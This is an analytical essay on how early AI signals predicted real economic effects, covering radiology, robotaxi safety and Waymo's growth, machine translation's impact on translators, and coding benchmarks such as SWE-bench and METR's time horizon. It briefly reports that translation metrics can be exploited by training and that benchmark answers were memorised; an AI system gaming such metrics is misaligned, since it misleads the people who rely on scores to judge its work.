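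This fits his 2016 forecast better than it fits his advice to stop training radiologists. If "better than radiologists" means better at reading images, the forecast came true on some narrow tasks within ten years. But a tool that makes radiologists more efficient is a reason to stop training them only if the number of scans stays about the same. If US hospitals had followed the advice for five years, they would have lost up to about 6,000 new radiologists during a shortage, based on the number of training places in 2025.

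His forecast that radiologists would become unnecessary within ten years was wrong, but there is still a fair case that he was early. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) reports that Sweden has nearly halved the reading work in one kind of screening, and that a Mayo Clinic radiologist saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image with a tool she helped develop. Newer systems also cover far more of the job than CheXNet did. Still, nobody can test the claim that he was early without a new date for the forecast. If he was, the time AI saves on each scan should begin to outpace the growth in scans, and vacancies would probably fall well before the number of radiologists did.

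## Self-driving cars

A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, saves the cost of a driver only if its software can handle almost everything without a person behind the wheel, whereas software that reads X-rays can be worth buying even if a radiologist still checks its work. By 2016, able researchers were moving into self-driving cars, test results were improving fast, and several companies were forecasting large robotaxi fleets for about 2020. A substantial service arrived in the mid-2020s, but it was much smaller than forecast and came mostly from Waymo.

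### From desert races to billion-dollar start-ups

The talent flow began with three driverless-vehicle contests that DARPA held between 2004 and 2007. In March 2004 no vehicle finished the desert course of about 140 miles, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's came first. In November 2007 six vehicles finished a 60-mile course of mock city streets, and Carnegie Mellon won.

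Google hired from both winning teams when it started its self-driving project in 2009. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, ran the project, and Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's 2007 team, later took over. The project became Waymo in 2016.

In February 2015 Carnegie Mellon University (2015) announced a research partnership with Uber. Uber then hired four of its faculty and 36 of its researchers and technicians, according to Reuters' *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016). Kell (2015) reports in *This may be Uber's most controversial move yet* that Uber offered some of them hundreds of thousands of dollars. A year later the partners had not worked together on any project. The robotics center that lost these people had brought in an average of $27 million a year but expected $14 million for 2016.

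The price of self-driving talent then rose quickly. In March 2016 General Motors (GM) bought Cruise, a start-up with about 40 employees, for a reported $1 billion. In August Uber agreed to pay a reported $680 million for Otto, a self-driving truck company that former Google engineers had founded months earlier. In February 2017 Ford committed $1 billion over five years to Argo AI, which was also only months old. Thrun said in 2016 that the going rate was about $10 million per engineer.

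By then the companies were largely hiring from each other. One of Argo's founders came from Google's project and the other from Uber's, and both had worked at Carnegie Mellon before that. Such moves added few people to the field, so an investor looking for an early signal would have had to notice the smaller move into Google in 2009.

### What the progress curves measured

The contest results improved faster than almost any benchmark, with the longest distance driven rising from seven miles to 132 in 19 months. But the desert courses had no traffic, and the mock city had no pedestrians or traffic lights. The contests showed that a car could follow a road and avoid obstacles, which is a small part of driving in San Francisco.

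KITTI, a benchmark that researchers in Karlsruhe and Chicago released in 2012, tested perception on recordings from German roads. On its standard test of finding cars in images, the best programs' scores rose from under 60% to nearly 90% in about four years. KITTI had no human baseline, and a program could score well without deciding how to respond to the cars it found.

The measure closest to real driving was the distance between human interventions. California required companies to report each time a test driver took over or the software gave up control. Google's cars averaged about 1,240 miles between interventions in the 15 months to November 2015 and about 5,130 in 2016. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, put the rate for human drivers at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. If the distance between interventions had kept growing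 about fourfold a year, it would have reached 526,000 miles in early 2020.

Progress was slower than the earlier trend implied. By 2019 Waymo's cars averaged about 13,200 miles between interventions, and at that slower pace they would have matched the distance human drivers travel between crashes around 2031. Neither that date nor the earlier projection means much, because most interventions would not have ended in a crash. Companies also chose where to test and had some freedom over which interventions to report, so a firm could improve its number by driving on easier roads.

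### Why 99.9% is not enough

Suppose a car meets ten situations per mile that require a decision, such as a merge or a double-parked van, and handles 99.9% of them correctly. It then fails once every 100 miles. Over a four-mile taxi ride the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.999^{40} \approx 3.9\%$$

or about one ride in 26. If one failure in 100 leads to a crash, the car crashes every 10,000 miles, roughly 50 times as often as a human driver by the reported-crash rate. Matching the human rate would take about 99.998%. The score would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the number of failures would have to fall by a factor of more than 50.

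Rare failures are also slow to count. Suppose a fleet's true rate of fatal failures per mile is $F$. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is about $e^{-nF}$, so to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than $F$, the fleet needs

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{F} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

miles with no deaths at all. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for injuries and crashes, and then asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was 20% better than people, allowing for some failures along the way.

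| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show the rate is no worse than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To show the rate is 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles in six years and been in 11 crashes. In Automotive Fleet, Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. That was too pessimistic for injuries, because it takes far fewer miles to show that a system is 80% safer than human drivers than to show that it is 20% safer. But nobody in 2016 knew how large the improvement would be.

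### The forecasts for about 2020

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2012, Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will be able to ride within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, three years late |
| 2015, Urmson: his team aims to ensure that his son, then 11, will not need a driver's license in four and a half years | Missed |
| August 2016, Ford: robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals, in high volume, in 2021 | Never built in volume |
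| September 2016, John Zimmer of Lyft: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Wrong |
| May 2017, RethinkX, a think tank that the investor James Arbib co-founded: 95% of US passenger miles in self-driving electric fleets by 2030 | Open, but very far off |
| November 2017, GM: robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, on a small scale |
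| March 2018, Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, able to give a million rides a day, by 2020 | About 4,500 cars of all kinds and somewhat over 70,000 rides a day in 2026 |
| April 2019, Elon Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020. Tesla began rides in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the car |

None of the forecasts that have come due came true on time. Brin's forecast that the public would be able to ride in self-driving cars was off by three years. The forecasts about volume were much worse. Six years after the date by which Waymo forecast a million rides a day, it provides about one-fourteenth of that number.

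### Argo, Cruise and Waymo

Uber was the first to leave the self-driving business. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and in December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, which Urmson had co-founded. Argo closed in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on its investment in Argo and said that profitable, fully self-driving vehicles at scale were a long way off.

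Cruise had begun carrying paying passengers without a driver. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had withheld information about the crash. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

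Crash data had already shown a difference between Cruise and Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco and found that driverless Cruise cars crashed more often than human ride-hailing drivers, while driverless Waymo cars crashed less often. The comparison rests on about a million miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise, and most of the crashes were minor. It was still more informative than talent or money, because both companies had plenty of each.

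Waymo grew slowly at first and then quickly. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026. The service covers 15 US cities, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. The fleet has 4,488 vehicles, the number Waymo recalled in November 2026, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

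Growth has since slowed. In November, eight months after announcing 500,000 trips a week, Waymo was still reporting "over half a million", according to FutureSearch, which publishes machine-written forecasts. FutureSearch calls Waymo's target of a million by the end of 2026 highly improbable. In California, where the regulator publishes monthly counts, Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that weekly rides were only about 8% above April's peak.

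The California data also show how a robotaxi service can run with software that still needs help. Remote staff assisted Waymo's cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles. This rate is not comparable with the 5,130 miles between interventions in 2016, because a test driver in 2016 had to be ready to take over at once, whereas a car that recognizes a problem can stop and wait for advice. The service can therefore run despite many failures, as long as very few go unnoticed by the cars.

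### Crash comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's safety record is now strong. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes peer-reviewed work in which Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared its driverless cars with human drivers over 7.1 million miles. The driverless cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The team's later study, of 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries.

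Waymo's employees wrote both studies, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to police, and 81% fewer with injuries. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported, and different judgments would change these figures.

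*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study in which Waymo cars, over 25.3 million miles, had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers would have had.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two limits of the IIHS study. The study doesn't cover freeways, where people have 22% of their police-reported crashes, and robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. The second limit could matter a good deal, because 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider in the third quarter of 2026. But empty cars cannot explain the results for pedestrians, who are just as exposed to a car without riders. Over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had about 93.

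Deaths are still too rare for a separate comparison. Americans driving the same distance at the 2013 national death rate would have had about three deaths. The mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles, but that minimum applies only if there are no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

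These comparisons leave out freeways, which have been Waymo's main trouble in 2026. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times between October 1 and late November, without a collision, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Waymo would have driven about 15 million miles in California alone in the six weeks before the freeway service stopped. That is less than one entry per million miles, though the rate per freeway mile was certainly higher. California's regulator called the entries an imminent hazard to road workers and banned Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

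In one of the California incidents, three Waymo cars drove into the same construction zone. Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet all run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake. Fixes can also fail, and federal investigators are examining why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

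### Economic effects by late 2026

Robotaxis have had a measurable economic effect at one firm, but it is small compared with the cost. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and other businesses had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong. At $20 a ride, half a million rides a week would bring in about $130 million a quarter. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February, which reflects the sales they expect it to make in the future.

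Any effect of self-driving cars on drivers would be hard to find in national data. If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, Waymo does the work of about 6,250 full-time drivers, while more than a million Americans drive for Uber or Lyft, most of them part-time. The 6,250 figure overstates the loss of work, because some Waymo passengers would not otherwise have taken a ride. Local effects could be much larger. The research firm YipitData estimated that by late 2024 Waymo had 22% of the ride-hailing market in the part of San Francisco it served, about the same as Lyft. The best way to look for an early effect would be to compare drivers' earnings there with those in similar cities without robotaxis.

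Removing the driver had not lowered fares as forecasters expected. The price-comparison app Obi checked prices in San Francisco in spring 2025 and found that Waymo averaged $20.43 a ride, against $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Passengers were paying more for a car without a driver, which is good evidence of demand.

Insurers have strong evidence that these cars generate fewer claims, but little reason yet to change what other drivers pay. FutureSearch estimates that Waymo's cars drive 6 million miles a week. At that rate, they account for about 0.01% of the roughly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year, so even a perfect record would barely change total claims nationwide. Even so, Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes through June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

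### What an investor could have known in 2016

The signals correctly indicated that self-driving cars would work and find customers. A public driverless service began 11 years after Google's first hires in 2009 and four years after the acquisitions of 2016. Weekly rides reached half a million 17 years after the hires and ten years after the acquisitions. The signals were a false alarm if the predicted effect is the one that Ford, Lyft and GM described for about 2020.

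Some data from 2016 pointed to a longer wait. In its first report to California, which covered 424,000 miles, Google listed 69 times a test driver had taken over for safety. Google replayed these in simulation and found that the car would have hit something in 13 of them, or about once every 33,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that people crash once every 262,000 miles, including unreported crashes, so Google's software would have crashed about eight times as often. The comparison is rough because some simulated collisions were with traffic cones or were another driver's fault.

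Closing the eightfold gap would take three halvings of the rate. If the rate halved every year, Google's cars would match people in about 2019, and if it halved every two years, in about 2022. The evidence therefore could not rule out a first driverless service in 2020, and Waymo did open one that year. The evidence gave much less support to forecasts of mass fleets, because proving safety would take further years of driving and each new city would bring new failures. Urmson told an audience in March 2016 that the wait might be three years in some places and thirty in others, because the cars would come first where the roads were easy and the weather was good.

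Talent data would not have provided that answer. They also would not have helped an investor choose a company, because Waymo, Uber and Argo all employed veterans of Carnegie Mellon and Google.

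## Machine translation and the work of translators

A translation with one wrong sentence in 100 is often good enough, but a car that fails once every 100 miles still needs a driver. Machine translation has reduced demand for human translators, while radiology software and robotaxis have not clearly reduced demand for radiologists or drivers.

Early work on machine translation proved to be a false alarm. According to Frey's *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*, the first significant attempt came in 1954, on an IBM computer, and Cold War interest in Russian scientific papers kept the work going. In 1966 the ALPAC report questioned whether machine translation was feasible, and research funding fell. Babel Fish became available to the public in 1997, and Google Translate followed in 2006.

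### How researchers score a translation

The older automatic measures compare a program's output with a reference, which is a person's translation of the same text. BLEU, the best known, counts how many of the output's single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs also appear in the reference. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are these four shares, and the output is as long as the reference, the score is

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

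Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Tuesday". The output "The minister quit on Tuesday" is correct but shares no three-word run with the reference, so its BLEU score is 0. "The minister resigned on Thursday" gets the day wrong but scores 67. Researchers pool the counts of matching runs over a whole test, so a real system almost never scores 0, but the score still depends more on resemblance to the reference than on accuracy.

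Newer measures, such as COMET, use a neural network to predict the rating a person would give. They agree better with human judgment, but in *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) warn that these measures have hidden biases and that developers can train systems to exploit them.

Human raters may score a translation from 0 to 100, choose the better of two, or mark every error. This is expensive, and raters differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency, as *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) points out. Scores from different rounds of rating are also not comparable, so forecasters had no long series of human ratings to extrapolate. They could extrapolate BLEU, an automatic metric, but no fixed BLEU score marks human-level translation.

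### The switch to neural networks

Until 2016 Google Translate divided a sentence into short phrases, found likely translations for each in a huge collection of existing translations, and joined them. The neural system that replaced it reads the whole sentence first, then writes the translation piece by piece, considering what it has already written. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that, in side-by-side human ratings, the neural system made about 60% fewer errors than the old one on several popular language pairs and came close to the accuracy of average bilingual translators on some test sets.

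Google Translate was already widely used before Google switched to the better system. In May 2016, people used it to translate about 143 billion words a day, roughly twice the 2012 volume, according to *Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018).

### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately an English version conveyed its meaning.

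| Translation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| Professional translators working from scratch | 68.5 |
| People correcting Google Translate's output | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system in a 2017 contest | 62.3 |
| The contest's own human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public service | 56.0 |
| Google's public service | 54.1 |

Whether machine translation had reached human parity depends on which human translation is the baseline. Sogou had already matched the contest's own human translation, which contained known errors, so an observer using that baseline would have announced parity a year earlier. Customers also could not use the system that reached parity. It combined the output of nine models, and the public services scored 13 to 15 points lower.

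The research system scored 28.4 on BLEU, two points above the best 2017 contest result. That gain alone would not have suggested an unusual advance. Hassan and colleagues call comparisons of BLEU scores nearly useless once machine translation approaches human quality.

### Sentences and whole documents

Five months later, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the same machine and human translations with a different method. Professional translators with nearly 14 years' experience on average saw both versions and chose the better one or called a tie. They compared some translations as single sentences and others as whole articles of about eight sentences on average.

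Asked which version was more accurate, the raters chose the machine translation 50% of the time for single sentences and showed no significant preference for either version. For whole articles, they chose the machine translation 37% of the time, a significant preference for the human translation. One six-sentence article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine gave it three different names, including "Twitter Move Car". Each name could seem acceptable in a single sentence, but the changes would confuse someone reading the whole article.

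The verdict on accuracy therefore changed only when the raters were professionals and saw the whole document. A separate group saw only the English and judged which version read better. They preferred the human translation even for single sentences, choosing the machine's version 32% of the time, compared with 22% for articles.

Läubli and colleagues used only 55 articles, and their raters often disagreed, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Contest organizers commonly used the same texts to test translation in both directions, so some of the "Chinese" articles were translations from English. Läubli and colleagues also removed this flaw by using only articles first written in Chinese. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral and colleagues (2018) reassessed Microsoft's claim under conditions they considered fairer.

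Machine translation has since passed a stricter test in the annual WMT contest, where experts mark the errors in both machine and human translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) found that a human reference translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. By this standard, machine translation reached parity with human translation about six years after Microsoft announced that it had. The human references also varied in quality, and experts found errors in 19% to 87% of their segments, depending on the language pair.

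Machine translation still makes simple mistakes. Zouhar and colleagues collected 3,456 inputs, across 109 languages, for which at least eight of ten automatic translations were wrong. In one, two new nurses share the men's 100-meter world record, but leading models translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for women. Contributors looked for difficult cases, so the collection does not show how often ordinary translations fail.

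### Google Translate and American translators

*Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) provides the best evidence of an effect on jobs. It compares 695 local labor markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as a phone app. Translator employment did worse where people adopted Google Translate more. Frey estimates that there were about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs nationally between 2010 and 2023 than there would otherwise have been.

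Places where people use Google Translate heavily may differ in other ways that affect translators. To account for this, Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable, something that shifts the use of Google Translate but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which check for the effect where none should exist. Both methods supported the finding, so it is fairly good evidence of causation, although local interest in Google Translate is only a rough guide to what paying clients do.

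According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, growth in the number of US interpreters and translators slowed to a very low rate around 2010, and their pay relative to other workers peaked at about the same time. Frey notes that the industry's revenue still rose from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. That increase of about 10% was smaller than the rise in consumer prices, which was about 18%.

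### Merali's experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity: Experimental Evidence in LLM-Assisted Translation* (2024), Yale economist Ali Merali measured how much translators benefit from better models. Merali randomly assigned each of 300 professional translators one of 13 language models or no AI, and they translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Three experienced translators graded the results on a seven-point scale, and a grade of six or more earned a bonus.

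Translators without AI took an average of 601 seconds per task, while those using any of the models took 414 seconds, 31% less, and got slightly but not significantly higher grades. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model cut the time by a further 12.3%, raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations and raised earnings per minute by 16.1%.

A tenfold increase in model compute cut the time by 21.1% for translators who had been slower than the median on a first task without AI, and by 4.9% for the faster ones. Merali calls these groups low-skilled and high-skilled, but speed is only part of skill, and slower people have more time to save. Merali also projects a gain of at least 6.9% in US productivity over ten years. The evidence for that projection is much weaker, because it assumes that larger models will bring proportionally similar gains in other work.

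In the experiment, translators kept the benefit of working faster because the pay per task was fixed. Agencies in the real market have cut the pay. Many now send translators machine output to correct, which the industry calls post-editing. The Financial Times interviewed a Czech subtitler whose agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video, and a translator of legal and financial texts who reported cuts of about 50% per word. If AI reduces working time by 31%, as in Merali's experiment, and the agency halves the rate, hourly pay changes by a factor of

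$$\frac{0.5}{1 - 0.31} \approx 0.72$$

The translator is more productive but earns 28% less per hour. With a cut as large as the subtitler's, hourly earnings would fall by more than half. Some translators say that careful post-editing takes longer than translating from scratch, which would reduce hourly earnings even further.

### Rates, income and jobs after 2022

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought a further fall in demand. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao et al., 2023) compares translators on a freelance platform with similar freelancers in construction design, whose work ChatGPT could hardly do. Relative to that group, translators accepted 9.0% fewer translation jobs after the release. The Financial Times cites a much larger fall in new translation projects on major online marketplaces, of almost 50% in two years. That figure covers a longer period and has no comparison group, so some of the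 fall may have other causes.

Freelancers seem to have lost volume first. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that translators' earnings on such platforms fell without a significant change in prices. But rates have since dropped in several countries:

- In China, typical rates fell from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200 or less, according to Huxiu, which interviewed four translators.
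- In Estonia, a page paid about €12 in 2019, and some bids are now below €8, according to Press.lv.
- In Japan, the combined revenue of 100 translation companies fell by 9.7% between 2022 and 2025, and their profit by 70.7%, according to Nippon.com.

In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, more than a third of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income, according to CNN's *Like digging ‘your own professional grave’* (2026). People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey.

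In June 2024, Michigan Public reported that the predicted mass loss of translators' jobs had not happened. A decline is now visible in US statistics. According to the Financial Times, translators' share of employment is almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay is consistently below the average for all workers for the first time. These data exclude freelancers, who are probably worse off. They also include interpreters, who lost work in the pandemic, so AI may not explain the whole decline.

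China is a partial exception. The industry's output shrank in 2025, but the number of people working in translation is still growing by 0.9% a year, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. The output figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation, so some of the missing revenue may have moved to them.

Translators are also unusual among workers who use AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Danish records, which found no effect of chatbots on individual earnings or hours.

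### The lead time

The lead time depends heavily on which signal starts the clock.

| Signal | Measured effect | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate app, 2010 | Slower growth in US translator jobs from about 2010 | Close to zero |
| Google's neural switch, 2016 | Fewer freelance jobs in the languages it covered | Probably a year or two |
| Google's neural switch, 2016 | Fall in the number of US translators from about 2021 | About 5 years |
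| Microsoft's parity claim, 2018 | The same fall | About 3 years |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 9% fewer jobs accepted by freelancers | About a year or less |
| Machines outrank human references, 2024 | All of the above | None: the effects came first |

The second row comes from *Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?*, which used Google's switch to neural translation as a natural experiment. Freelance translation jobs fell considerably in the languages the neural system covered, and they fell more for standardized texts than for creative ones. The lead time is inferred, because this kind of comparison is convincing only if jobs fall soon after the switch.

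Growth in translators' jobs slowed while machine translation was still plainly worse than human translation, because it was free and many readers needed only the gist. An investor who waited for machine translation to match human quality would have missed the start of the slowdown. Talent flows were not an earlier sign, since the slowdown began before AI researchers' pay rose sharply in the early 2010s. The 2016 jump in machine translation quality did come about five years before translators' employment fell.

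But a correct forecast about translators would not have guaranteed a large return. Direct sales of machine translation, excluding general AI subscriptions, were about $1.4 billion in 2025, according to Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*. Much of the benefit has gone to people who pay nothing. Khosla's OpenAI investment, by contrast, produced its return well before any clear effect on employment.

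### Why the effect came early, and where people still have an edge

A translation is a file, so a client can replace a translator with software without buying equipment or changing a building. Many translators are freelancers who charge by the word, page or minute, so a client can send them 10% less work the next month without laying anyone off, whereas a hospital that wants fewer radiologists has to reorganize a department. Clients often run a text through an AI tool first, as *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) describes, so the translator corrects a draft instead of translating the whole text.

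Most translation needs no license or regulator's approval, and many errors do little harm. John Zimmerman, whose nonprofit translates Wikipedia articles with AI, told the BBC that unchecked output is often suitable for internal documents and product lists. It is not suitable for an encyclopedia. Realtid describes a study of 119 articles in which editors changed 27% of the AI's text before publication, and 5 to 6% of the errors altered the meaning.

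Human translators keep their advantage where mistakes have serious consequences. A medical translator told the BBC that an AI text had changed "micro" to "milli", which would make a dose a thousand times too high. Fluent output makes such errors harder to notice. Some clients still pay well for such work. The founder of a Chinese company that specializes in medicine told Huxiu that a full day of high-end interpreting now pays up to 8,000 yuan, compared with 3,500 in 2017.

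Literary translation is safer from automation than most translation work, but publishers of genre fiction have begun to switch to AI. Harlequin France announced that it would end its freelance translators' contracts and use AI, according to *The human touch* in Cambrian News.

Rules protect some of translators' remaining work. Some courts and government agencies require an expert human translator to sign off on documents, according to an article quoted by Chemjobber (2023). That protection could disappear quickly. A bill in Wisconsin would let courts use machine translation in civil and criminal cases, though opponents had so far blocked it as of early 2026, according to CNN Portugal's *A Inteligência Artificial está a tirar-me o emprego* (2026).

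## Coding benchmarks and the software industry

Programming is the strongest recent case for judging AI's economic prospects by its test scores. In 2023 the best language model fixed about 2% of the bugs in a standard test, and by late 2025 the best one fixed about 81% in a cleaned-up version of that test. Over the same period AI coding tools grew into a business with billions of dollars in annual sales. Their effect on programmers' productivity is harder to measure, and economists still dispute their effect on jobs.

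### How SWE-bench works

Many software projects keep their code in public on the website GitHub, where users report bugs and programmers propose changes to fix them. The people who run the project, its maintainers, decide whether to merge each change. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this record into a benchmark in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

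A model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, which averages about 438,000 lines. In one task, the web framework Django accepts usernames ending in a line break, and a person fixed this by changing the end of a search pattern. The model has to write its own fix without seeing the tests. It succeeds only if the tests for the bug pass and the older tests, which check that nothing else has broken, still pass.

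The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. A simple search program chose which files it saw and often missed the ones that needed changing. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%. Later models work as agents, which open files, run commands and try again when something fails. Scores have therefore risen because of better software around the models as well as better models.

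SWE-bench has no human baseline, so the curve of model scores has no point that marks human parity. Each problem was once solved by someone, but Jimenez and colleagues did not measure how often a programmer new to the project would succeed under the same conditions as the models.

### From 2% to saturation

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems in SWE-bench and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became the industry's usual coding benchmark.

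| Date | Model | Version of the test | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Original | 2.0% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Verified | 49% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Verified | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 80.9% |

Progress then slowed, partly because of the benchmark itself. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests rejected correct solutions over details the description never mentioned, such as the name of a function. In another 26, the tests checked for features the description did not request.

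OpenAI picked problems that its model found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems are 16% of the 500, well above the 5 to 10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated in *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that solved all the problems except these 82 would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% was already close to the ceiling.

Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI got models from three companies, including its own, to reproduce human fixes or problem descriptions from memory. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some of those flaws raise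 scores, because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass.

Memorized answers probably do not explain most of the improvement. The data company Snowflake built a test from 65 changes to its own code, nearly all from a private collection of 43 million lines. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports that the best agent solved 62 of them at least once in three tries. That agent was Snowflake's own, but rival products using the same Claude model passed about as many attempts. The agents passed 55% of attempts at changes that spanned two programming languages, compared with 80% for changes in Java alone.

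### METR's time horizon

A benchmark that saturates in a year or two is a poor basis for a long forecast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore devised a measure that can keep rising as long as someone adds harder tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

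The first version used 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, from choosing the right file in a few seconds to projects of many hours. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%.

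OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Models typically reached 80% success only on tasks four to six times shorter than their horizon. If the factor for o3 is five, $\beta$ is about 0.86, and the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a 22-minute task and a 22% chance on an eight-hour task. It gives a 99% chance only on tasks of about half a minute. METR has too few suitable tasks to check the half-minute estimate, but it illustrates why a model with a long horizon may still need supervision.

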